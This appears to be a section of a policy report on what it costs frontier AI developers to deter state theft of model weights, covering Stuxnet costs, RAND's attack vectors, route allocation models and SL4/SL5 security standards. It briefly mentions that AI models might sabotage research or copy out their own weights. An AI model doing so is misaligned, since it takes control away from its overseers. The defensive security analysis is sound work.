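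Skilled labour made up most of the cost of Stuxnet for both sides, according to Slayton's policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). The attackers' main expense was intelligence. They had to know exactly how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, and engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person without storing it on a computer. *More on Stuxnet* (2013), on Schneier on Security, includes an estimate that well over half of the development cost went on hiding the attack, since the attackers wanted the damage to look like the result of unreliable equipment.

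Other estimates of the total differ about a hundredfold. Langner, a security consultancy whose founder analysed the malware, put the development cost at around $10 million. According to Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024), journalists at the Dutch newspaper Volkskrant arrived at $1 billion after a two-year investigation, although Graham Cluley's *Stuxnet* describes that figure as "an almost throwaway remark". Part of the difference may come from what each estimate includes, since the operation needed spies and nuclear engineers as well as code.

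The technical cost of stealing weights is probably lower than Stuxnet's. Slayton stresses that breaking into information systems is relatively cheap and that physical damage makes an operation expensive. Copying a file doesn't require an understanding of equipment like the centrifuges at Natanz. But Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, also describes Natanz as a "hardened, unnetworked, isolated target" with rather cheap security measures. A frontier developer could isolate some of its systems similarly, but not every copy of a model it serves to the public.

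If Slayton's central figures are right, the attackers spent about ten times as much as Iran, and the attack still went ahead. By Slayton's account, it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers accepted a cost of hundreds of millions because they cared about something worth billions. Making an attack cost ten times as much as the defence does not deter an attacker if G is higher than the cost of the attack.

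Valeriano objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replies that researchers often study events because they are influential rather than typical. The objection is weaker for weight theft, since a top-priority operation against one of two or three possible targets would also be an outlier.

### How AI changes the cost

AI can lower the cost of both building a capability and using it. A model that finds flaws and writes tools replaces some of the skilled work that accounted for most of Stuxnet's cost. Governments also find skilled people the hardest resource to get. Smeets quotes a military cyber commander who said the main problem for effective operations was "people, people, people", because staff who can write code can earn much more in private companies. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command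 asked in May 2026 for $138 million for AI in cyber operations, up from about $5 million. The money is for intelligence and defence as well as attacks, and is still small compared with a budget of several billion dollars.

Industry expects attacks to get cheaper quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Sabin, 2026) links the letter to a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure, including one on American water systems in which the attackers used a script apparently written by AI. Experts told Axios, which published the article, that attackers used to need a great deal of time to understand such systems and that AI is drastically reducing it. Stuxnet was expensive because it required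 this kind of specialised knowledge. However, some signatories sell security products, and the letter contains no commitments or deadlines.

Defenders can use the same models, and those with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had a head start of several months. Slayton notes that a defender has complete access to its own system, while an attacker has a limited set of ways in. A developer can therefore search its own source code, which an outsider may never see.

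Whether defenders gain more than attackers may depend on how thoroughly both sides search for flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. Suppose a system has ten flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with the same chance, and the attacker needs at least one flaw that the defender has missed. As that chance rises from 10% to 50%, the attacker's probability of success rises from about 61% to 94%, but it falls back to 61% when the chance reaches 90%.

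| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools help the attacker at first because the attacker finds more flaws while the defender still misses many. Once both sides can find nearly every flaw, few remain that the defender hasn't found and fixed. The calculation ignores timing, so it overstates the security of a defender that is slow to make repairs. It also assumes that the defender searches as hard as the attacker, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns that many companies won't.

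In 2025 Guo and colleagues expected AI to favour attackers at first, but found that most AI-driven attacks on software had taken place only in research settings. The attacks of 2026 have made that finding out of date. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects arguments on both sides and does not settle whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

Faster repair also shortens the time a state can use its tools. If defenders fix the flaws behind the illustrative $500 million capability after ten operations instead of 50, its building cost per operation rises from $10 million to $50 million, and the state may decide not to replace it. But a state that expects to lose its tools soon anyway loses less if they are exposed, so it has a stronger reason to use them at once on its most valuable target.

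### Ordinary targets and hardened ones

Most of the evidence on cheaper attacks is about ordinary targets. The August letter is mainly about hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is mainly about organisations that are slow to update their defences. The cost of attacking such targets is mostly labour, which AI can replace. To attack a well-protected developer, a state may have to pay for things that AI replaces less easily, such as recruiting an insider, getting physical access or putting a rare tool at risk. The next table gives an illustrative comparison in which AI cuts the cost of the replaceable work by 80%.

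| Target | Work AI can do | Other costs | Total before AI | Total with AI | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1 million | $0.1 million | $1.1 million | $0.3 million | 73% |
| Hardened | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million | $84 million | 16% |

In the contest model, the price of deterrence would nearly quadruple for the ordinary target and rise by 19% for the hardened one. The result depends entirely on how the costs divide between the two columns, and nobody has published that breakdown for an attack on a frontier developer. Stuxnet, the only attack on a hardened target considered here, predates frontier AI models. A developer protected mainly by the complexity of its systems should expect c to fall by much more than 16%, because AI is good at understanding complicated systems.

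### What outsiders cannot observe

The public knows about the 231 operations because someone leaked the documents, and about Stuxnet because it failed to stay hidden. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* recounts an accusation from the documentary *Zero Days* that Israel used the malware so aggressively that the Iranians were almost certain to notice. A quieter operation might never have come to light. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began modifying electric typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad to transmit every keystroke. The Defense Science Board says the United States learned of the 16 altered machines only through a tip from another country's intelligence service.

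Valeriano is more hopeful about measurement, arguing that many breaches are public and that war games could supply estimates of the chance of success. Slayton answers that little can be learned about the cost of even a public breach, because intruders rarely disclose the failed efforts they also paid for. In 2015 she asked an organiser of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a breach took. The organisers had not counted, partly because recording each attempt would have distracted the attackers, and they did not think the exercise was realistic enough to provide good data.

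Publicly known operations may be unusually expensive, because large ones involve more people and leave more traces, or unusually cheap, because careless ones get caught. Budgets and the Stuxnet estimates mostly measure the cost of building a capability. The deterrence threshold depends on the cost of using it once more, for which there is the least public evidence.

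## Defending many routes against an attacker who picks the cheapest

A state can try to reach a developer's weights over the network, through a supplier, by entering a building or by recruiting an employee. Each route has its own cost, and the state needs only one. Deterrence therefore depends on the cost of the cheapest open route.

To compare routes, a developer has to account for failed attempts. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, a state that keeps trying spends c/s on average to succeed. For example, if an attempt costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of success, the route costs $20 million on average. The developer can raise that cost by making attempts more expensive or less likely to succeed.

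### RAND's list of attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a technique that helps an attacker reach and copy the weights. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list to algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and design know-how behind AI models, and identified 44 vectors.

| Category | Examples | Vectors for weights (2024) | Vectors for insights (2026) |
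|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software flaws | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | Deceiving staff, using exposed passwords | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access control | Flaws in the system that checks who may enter | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the security system | Configuration mistakes, poorly protected copies | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific | Flaws in machine-learning software | 5 | 5 |
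| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, reaching isolated networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | Break-ins, planted devices | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | Compromised products or vendors | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, planted employees | 5 | 7 |

An attack vector is usually one step in an operation that combines several. A route costs the attacker the total of all its steps, so one very expensive step can be enough to protect it. But RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect an organisation from the others.

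States also have routes that criminals lack. RAND judged eight of the 38 vectors infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for state operations (OC4 or OC5). The experts it consulted mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. A developer therefore knows least about the cost of the routes that matter most against a state. RAND also assumes that security experts don't yet know about some vectors, so the cheapest route may not be on the list.

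### Raising the cheapest routes together

To deter a state, the developer has to make every route cost the attacker at least G. It should start with the cheapest route, raise its cost to match the next cheapest, and then raise the two together. It should spend nothing on a route that already costs more than G.

Suppose that the network route costs the state $20 million, the insider route $80 million and the physical route $300 million, and that each dollar of defence adds a dollar to the cost of one route. The next table shows the spending needed to deter states with different values of G, in millions of dollars.

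| State's gain (G) | Spending on network route | On insider route | On physical route | Price of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 180 | 120 | 0 | 300 |
| 400 | 380 | 320 | 100 | 800 |

The price of deterrence is the sum of G − cᵢ over every route whose starting cost, cᵢ, is less than G. Quadrupling G multiplies the price by eight, because more routes then cost less than G. Each additional dollar of G costs the developer two dollars once the insider route is worth using, and three dollars once the physical route is too. In the contest model, the price rose only in proportion to G.

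Spending the money in the wrong place can waste most of it. If the developer put $300 million into the network route alone, that route would cost the state $320 million, so the state would use the insider route for $80 million instead. The first $60 million of the developer's spending would raise the state's cost, and the other $240 million would be wasted. If the developer overlooked a fourth route open at $30 million, even $800 million spent on the other three would leave the state's cost at $30 million.

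Spending also raises the state's cost less on some routes than on others. Suppose that each dollar spent on the insider route adds only 25 cents to the state's cost. Deterring a state with a G of $200 million then costs $660 million instead of $300 million, and $480 million of that goes to the insider route. The defender has to spend this much where money achieves the least because leaving that route cheap would make the rest of the budget useless.

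### Why an attacker who chooses is different

The developer should divide its budget differently against accidents than against attackers. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found that when chance decides which site suffers, a defender with a limited budget should concentrate it on the sites where the money has the greatest impact. When an adversary decides, the defender should spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Both solutions assume that damage falls linearly with spending, and neither matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion to risk.

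Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make a related criticism of methods designed for engineering failures. These methods assign each event a probability, but attackers can research their options before deciding what to do. A developer that ranked attack routes by how often they had been used would have the same problem, because the ranking would change as soon as the developer acted on it.

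The developer also may not know which route a state prefers. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, studied a defender who is unsure how an attacker values several targets. The attacker sees the defences before picking one target. They found that the best plan sometimes leaves a target undefended, or more vulnerable than it needs to be even when better protection is free. Bier's earlier report on the same model, also titled *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), notes that the model also fits different types of attack on a single target, so it can describe different routes to one set of weights.

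Protecting one route can raise the chance of theft, even if the protection is free. In a hypothetical case, a state will make one attempt, either over the network, which succeeds 10% of the time, or through an insider, which succeeds 30% of the time. The developer can't improve security against insiders. There is a 50% chance that the state values a theft by either route equally, so it uses an insider. Otherwise, it wants to avoid a spy scandal and values a network theft four times as much as an insider theft, so it attacks over the network. The average chance of theft is 20%. If the developer cuts the success rate of the network route to 5%, both types of state use an insider, and the chance of theft rises to 30%.

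This happens because the state always attacks somehow. Once Bier gives the attacker an opportunity cost, such as the value of attacking someone else, better protection can also deter it from attacking. A developer therefore has no reason to hold back on any route that costs less than G if it can afford to make every route unattractive. Kjell Hausken, in a separate paper also titled *Choosing what to protect*, points out that the model leaves out how much effort the attacker makes. A state that responded to better defences by increasing its effort would be harder to steer.

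Like Bono, Bier finds that separate owners of targets spend too much in total because each pushes attacks onto the others. She adds that a nominally central decision maker can do the same. At an AI developer, the teams for networks, buildings, suppliers and staff might each have their own budget and answer only for breaches by their own route. Each team would then have a reason to keep strengthening a route that was already too expensive for the state to attack. One person with authority over the whole budget could move the money to the route that is cheapest to attack.

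In Bier's model the defender does better by making its defences public, because it can then steer or deter the attacker. She sees exceptions where protection comes in indivisible units, such as an airline system that can't put an armed marshal on every flight and does better to hide which flights have one. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, describes a dilemma for a defender who knows its weak points when the attacker does not. Spending more on a very vulnerable site protects it, but may also reveal the weakness. This is another reason to publicise the overall strength of the defences but not their details.

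### Winning on every front

The analysis so far assumes that the state uses one route at a time. It could also try several at once, and the developer would have to stop them all. The chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of routes tried, as it does with repeated attempts. For illustration, if each of 20 routes independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 36%.

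Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed a conflict in which the defender must win on every front and the attacker on only one. When there are many fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on each one. In equilibrium, the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort. A large number of fronts is enough to cause this, whereas Ebel and Mitra's defender sometimes did best to spend nothing because its system was too vulnerable to be worth fixing.

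Real attackers may not use every route. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* tested two versions of this conflict in experiments. In one version, each side's spending at a target affects its chance of winning there. In this version, theory predicts that the attacker will attack every target, but participants usually attacked only one. They also spent more and won more often when the prize was worth more to them. A state has the staff to run several operations at once, but each additional one costs money and could alert the developer to the others.

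Bono studies how far a developer can use those alerts. In his model, a developer has a fixed capacity for detecting attacks, such as the attention of its analysts, and divides it equally among N routes. A parameter γ (gamma) measures how much a signal on one route helps detection on the others, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. As a share of total capacity, the detection that protects each route is then

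[1 + γ × (N − 1)] / N

| How far the developer links detection (γ) | Detection per route with 10 routes | With 40 routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Without links, adding routes dilutes detection until it has almost no effect. The number of routes stops affecting how much a unit of defence achieves relative to a unit of attack when there are full links. Even modest links help a lot when there are many routes. With 40, raising the link strength γ from 0 to 0.1 makes detection on each route almost five times as strong.

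Full links cancel the attacker's advantage only in that comparison. The state still gets a chance on every route it tries. If, for illustration, each route has a 2% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 18% with ten routes and 55% with 40. The developer can link signals only if the attack leaves traces in more than one place, and an employee who copies files using ordinary permissions may leave a trace in just one. Bono notes that when the attack comes through a compromised supplier, linked detection can't catch the original compromise, only what the intruder does afterwards. He also assumes that all routes are alike, whereas a state would look for the one with the weakest detection.

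### Controls that every route must pass

In Bier's model, a defender with enough targets that all look alike to it should protect none of them, because each is very unlikely to be the one attacked. She suggests that raising the cost of attacking in general may then work better than strengthening individual targets. For a developer, this means looking for a control that affects every route.

In the three-route example, suppose each dollar spent on a shared control adds a dollar to the cost of every route. The developer then only has to bring the cheapest route up to G, because the others rise with it. The figures are in millions of dollars.

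| State's gain (G) | Price of deterrence, route by route | With a shared control |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 200 | 300 | 180 |
| 400 | 800 | 380 |

With the shared control, each additional dollar of G costs the developer one dollar however many routes there are, so the control's advantage grows with the number of routes. If there were 20 routes that each cost the attacker $20 million, deterring a state with a G of $100 million would cost the developer $1.6 billion route by route and $80 million with the shared control. A less efficient control can still be worth buying. If each dollar spent on it added only 40 cents to the cost of every route, it would cost less than separate defences when three routes were cheaper than G, but not when two were.

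The best candidate for such a control is a limit on how fast data can leave the place where the developer keeps the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than that, whatever the method of attack. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends building the limit into the network hardware. The developer could still make backups, but copying the weights would take long enough for the developer to notice and stop a theft. RAND includes such a hardware limit in its benchmark for SL4, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data.

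The limit can work even if nobody notices the theft. For example, copying 4 terabytes of weights at a limit of 10 gigabytes a day takes 400 days. Open models lag closed ones by much less than that, even in cybersecurity, so by the time a state had its complete copy, it could probably download a better model for free. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of requirements for the highest level of protection, treats the hardware limit as a cap on the risk that holds even if other controls fail.

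However, a limit on outgoing data also depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. That may not be true of a model with millions of users. A site that produced 100 billion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, would send out 400 gigabytes of text daily, which would equal the size of a 4-terabyte model every ten days. A thief might then be able to hide the weights among the ordinary traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that compression can help, since text usually compresses much better than weights. If the text shrank to a tenth of its size, the developer could lower the limit to 40 gigabytes a day, and a theft would take at least 100 days. The paper also suggests a stricter design for the most capable models, in which the capable model sends out only a few bits at a time to answer questions from a weaker model that writes the full text. An unreleased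 model, which may be the one a state most wants to steal, has far fewer users and so can have a much tighter limit.

A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a storage device. If the shared control in the example covered only the network and insider routes, deterring a state with a G of $400 million would cost $480 million, because the developer would have to strengthen the physical route separately. A copy of the weights stored where the limit does not apply creates another route. A thief may also target a rival lab that has no such limit.

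### Know-how that can leave in a conversation

No limit on data can protect an idea that fits into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some of the most valuable algorithmic insights are among the easiest to pass on. These insights are worth stealing because they reduce the computing power a state needs. As methods improved from 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

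Six of the 44 vectors are new, and most of these six involve people or surveillance, such as drawing information out of someone in conversation or learning it from a former employee. The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as the most serious threat. Experts also rated several vectors, including deceiving staff and exploiting employees' departures, as feasible even for amateurs with $1,000 to spend (OC1). These vectors work mainly because people and organisations make mistakes. The cheapest route to an insight may therefore cost a state only thousands of dollars.

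Where there is no shared exit to control, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. In the allocation rule, this reduces what the state can gain from any one route. Suppose that a developer's insights are worth $400 million to a state, and that the three routes from the earlier example lead to them. Protecting the insights as a whole would cost $800 million. If the developer divides them into four compartments worth $100 million each, with separate routes into each, deterrence costs $100 million per compartment, or $400 million in total. But if a single researcher knows what is in all four compartments, the state can again gain the full $400 million through one person.

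The highest of the report's five security levels therefore bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is especially hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Lost research time should be counted along with spending on guards and software, but the $400 million in the example doesn't include it.

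Stolen insights can't replace weights if the state needs a working model at once. The state needs computing power, data and engineers to use the insights, but it can then apply them to several generations of its own models. This makes those models better or cheaper, which improves the state's alternatives to stealing weights and so lowers G for the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at only level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. But that choice is likely to shift attackers toward the insights, because a state that gives up on the weights may recruit one of the researchers instead.

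## Whether defence can cost a state more than it will pay

A state stops attacking when s, the chance that one attempt succeeds, falls to about c/G, where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the value of the weights to the state. If G grows tenfold, the developer has to make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed. This could require modest extra spending or be impossible, depending on how fast spending lowers s.

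### How the price grows with the prize

The figures in this example are illustrative. A developer starts with an s of 50%, and each attempt costs the state $10 million, which is also RAND's upper limit for a standard state operation (OC4). The developer buys defence in units of $100 million, and z is the number of units. Three formulas describe what the money might achieve:

Halving: s = 0.5^(z + 1)

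Inverse: s = 0.5 / (z + 1)

Floor: s = 0.005 + 0.495 × 0.5^z

The halving and inverse formulas are Gordon and Loeb's Class II and Class I functions, with α = 1 and, for Class I, β = 1. The floor formula adds a chance of success per attempt that no amount of defensive spending removes. Here that floor is 0.5%, and each unit of spending halves the vulnerability above it.

| State's gain (G) | Deterrence threshold (s) | Price of deterrence, halving | Price, inverse | Price, floor |
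|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | $0.56 billion | $4.9 billion | $0.66 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $0.90 billion | $50 billion | No price is enough |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | $1.23 billion | $500 billion | No price is enough |

Under the halving formula, each tenfold rise in G adds about $330 million to the price of deterrence. If G is $100 billion, the developer spends little more than 1% of that amount. Under the inverse formula, the price is always about five times G, so deterrence makes sense only if the loss from a theft is far larger than the state's gain. Values of β above 1 fall between these two cases. If β is 2, the price rises roughly with the square root of G, and successive tenfold rises in G take it from $0.6 billion to $2.1 billion to $7 billion.

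With the floor, nothing deters a state whose G exceeds about $2 billion. The price of deterrence rises steeply just below that limit and reaches $1.1 billion for a G of $1.9 billion.

However, a state that can't be deterred won't necessarily succeed soon. In Ebel and Mitra's model, a state with a G of $10 billion would spend $3.2 billion on about 320 attempts at a developer on the floor, for an 80% chance of success. At 100 standard operations a year, all aimed at that developer, the attempts would take more than three years.

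The formulas also differ in how much a wrong estimate matters. Across the earlier valuation range for stolen weights, $0.3 billion to $54 billion, the price of deterrence rises from $0.4 billion to $1.1 billion under the halving formula, so a cautious developer could prepare for the highest figure. Under the inverse formula, it rises from $1.4 billion to $270 billion. If AI halved the cost of an attempt, the price of deterrence would rise by $100 million under the halving formula and roughly double under the inverse formula. Under the formula with a floor, the largest G that the developer could deter would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion.

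A developer can't tell from its first results which formula applies to it.

| Total spending | s with halving | s with inverse | s with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| $300 million | 6.3% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| $500 million | 1.6% | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| $1 billion | 0.05% | 4.5% | 0.55% |

Halving and the floor give almost the same results up to about $500 million, and the difference between them is hard to detect by testing. To be 95% confident that s is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 independent test attacks with no successes, carried out by testers as good as a state's operators. A developer therefore has to judge the lowest values of s mainly from how its defences work.

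### Layers, leftover flaws and the floor

If independent layers of defence cost the same and each stops half of the attempts that reach it, every new layer halves s, the share of attempts that succeed, for a fixed sum. RAND's security levels rely partly on independent layers, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At the illustrative 50% per layer, s would be 25%, 6.3% and 0.4% respectively. Isolation helps in a different way. It removes network connections, so attackers can't use them to reach the software, however many flaws it has.

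The inverse formula fits a defender that leaves its systems connected and keeps removing flaws from them. It removes the easiest flaws first, so each further improvement costs more. RAND cites 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the world's internet traffic, so the supply of flaws evidently doesn't run out quickly. The contest model also gives a price proportional to G.

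If one event can defeat every layer at once, adding layers cannot push s below the probability of that event. If a state has a 0.5% chance of recruiting an administrator who maintains all the layers, eight layers leave s at 0.9% instead of 0.4%, and sixteen would still leave it at 0.5%. Suppliers can have a similar effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights and did not breach the core networks, but the company had missed a route through its suppliers.

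Unknown flaws are the third likely source of a floor. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several unreported flaws at any time, and notes that organisations that spend heavily on security, including American intelligence agencies, have suffered severe breaches. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) may add a more recent case. It relays a New York Times report of 4 December that hackers tied to China are suspected of using AI tools to breach systems at several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

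Such breaches prove only that s was above zero. An agency that faced 1,000 independent attempts in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one breach even if s were 0.1%.

For a frontier developer, added security spending most plausibly keeps halving an attacker's chance of success until that chance reaches a floor. Layers and isolation can achieve a great deal, but some person, supplier or piece of hardware will usually be able to undermine several layers at once. Nobody has published an estimate of the floor. In the example, a floor of 0.5% is low enough to deter a state from pursuing a $2 billion prize, but deterring it from a $20 billion prize requires a floor of 0.05%.

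### What SL4 and SL5 require

The measures in RAND's two highest levels are mostly of the kind that favours halving.

| Area | SL4 | What SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of the weights | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data | A completely isolated network, except for models in production use |
| Computing | Confidential computing, in which the hardware shields the weights from the rest of the machine while using them | Mathematical verification of key hardware; hardware and software only from the company itself or extremely reliable sources |
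| People | Occasional integrity tests for employees; an advanced programme against insider threats | Supervised access for everyone; personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
| Organisation | Vetting of investors; a security team with the power to refuse compromises | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret American intelligence; security takes priority over keeping systems running |
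| Independent layers | 4 | 8 |

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so a company may have to change how it sets up its data centres. The security team must also have experience with intelligence agencies and be able to find unknown flaws itself.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that implementing all its measures would probably require help from the national security community. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It expected some measures to take years, and cost and effort to rise significantly with each security level. It gave no dollar figures, so the $100 million units above have no empirical basis.

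The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether the measures would work. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation. They disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity and collaboration. Some considered limits on outgoing data very useful and not very inconvenient, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

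A developer can also reach a security level without deterring a state. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most" standard operations, but a state can try again after a failure. Suppose a developer stops 99 out of 100 such operations, and each costs the state $10 million. A success then costs $1 billion on average, so a state with a G of $10 billion keeps trying, and 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success.

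If a top-priority operation (OC5) costs $1 billion and the developer stops nine out of ten, each success costs the state $10 billion on average. If the developer stops only six out of ten, which still counts as "most", each success costs $2.5 billion. To deter a state with a G of $10 billion, the developer would have to hold the chance of success to about 10% for a $1 billion operation and about 0.1% for a $10 million one. It would have to meet both limits because the state will choose whichever operation costs less per success.

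### Building SL5

The main effort to make SL5 possible is the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Two months later, one of its leaders wrote in *Security* that around 40 people were working to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart, 2025). By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100 people, including security engineers from frontier companies, and the group had published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, which notes that contributing doesn't imply endorsement.

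Under the draft's target, a company should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to by 2028 or 2029. This is possible only if it has already prepared the slowest parts, such as buildings and hardware. Switching does not undo earlier thefts, so a company would have to decide at least six months before it had a model that needed the protection.

The proposed network has no connection to the outside world. Separate enclaves inside it hold the weights, and each occupies a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code may run there, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted storage devices. The hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to remove the floor for theft over the network.

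The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists several problems that money can't solve quickly:

- Commercial AI chips still lack some of the protections it calls for, and their makers don't design them to resist physical attack. New security features take years to develop.
- No method reliably detects harmful material hidden in training data, and the draft acknowledges that the necessary breakthroughs may not come.
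- A private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. The draft describes its five-tier system as the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, and leaves open whether that is enough.
- AI models might themselves sabotage research or copy their own weights out. The draft treats this as a kind of insider threat but contains no measures specific to it.

Until better chips exist, every developer faces a temporary floor on s. Spending more this year can make those chips available sooner, but it can't lower s this year.

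Others have proposed a larger role for government. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national programme to reach SL5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development and massive investment. It argues that companies have too little incentive to pay for this themselves, and favours a partnership combining government resources with the companies' expertise. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* likewise finds that important defences against advanced state attackers remain underfunded, and recommends public research money for protecting chips and hardware supply chains.

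IAPS also wants a formal standard, introduced in phases, so that companies can credibly show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. This would partly close the gap between private and social loss, because a company with weak security would find it harder to raise money or win contracts even before any theft. Official standards are at an early stage. In 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, published a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal summary, describes the draft as proposing "basic security recommendations".

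### The cost in research speed and products

A developer can't always remove insider risk by spending more, but it can often reduce the risk by giving fewer people access to the weights and accepting slower work. Suppose that each person with access gives a state a 0.01% chance of success per attempt. With 500 such people, the state's chance can't fall below about 5%, and the developer can deter only states with a G below about $200 million. With 20 people, the minimum is 0.2% and the limit on G rises to about $5 billion. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that restricted software interfaces would ease the trade-off by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

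The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also requires two people to authorise critical operations. If a state has a 1% chance of recruiting any given employee, it has only a 0.01% chance of recruiting two particular ones, provided the chances are independent. Adding layers of defence can therefore lower part of the insider floor, though this one takes up a second person's time.

Security at this level slows research in other ways. Developers now sometimes spread a training run over several sites, but according to the draft standard, this may be infeasible if large transfers between enclaves have to go on physical devices. Researchers also have to wait for tests before they can run new code near the weights. Suppose these restrictions slow research by 10%, or 1.2 months a year, and each month of delay costs the company $500 million in profit. The delay would then cost $600 million every year, more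 than the one-off $560 million that deters a state with a G of $1 billion in the halving case. A complete budget for deterrence has to include these losses.

Restricting its products could cost a developer even more. A model on an isolated network can't serve customers over the internet, and if the company puts another copy on a connected system, a thief can target that copy instead. RAND recommends developing specialised devices that would let customers use a model without exposing its weights, but in 2024 these still needed research. Until that research succeeds, a developer has to choose between serving customers with its best model and giving that model the highest protection.

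The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* predicts that the choice will become easier. Its main intended user is a company close to automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Isolation would therefore cost the company less in lost sales. But the model would also be worth more to a state, which would gain an automated research staff by stealing it, so the developer would have to get further down the halving curve to reach the deterrence threshold.

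Competition discourages companies from adopting these defences. If only one company isolates its systems, it slows down while its rivals continue at full speed with weights that are easier to steal. A requirement that applied to every frontier developer in the country would remove that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, not states. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper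 that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly describes frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3.

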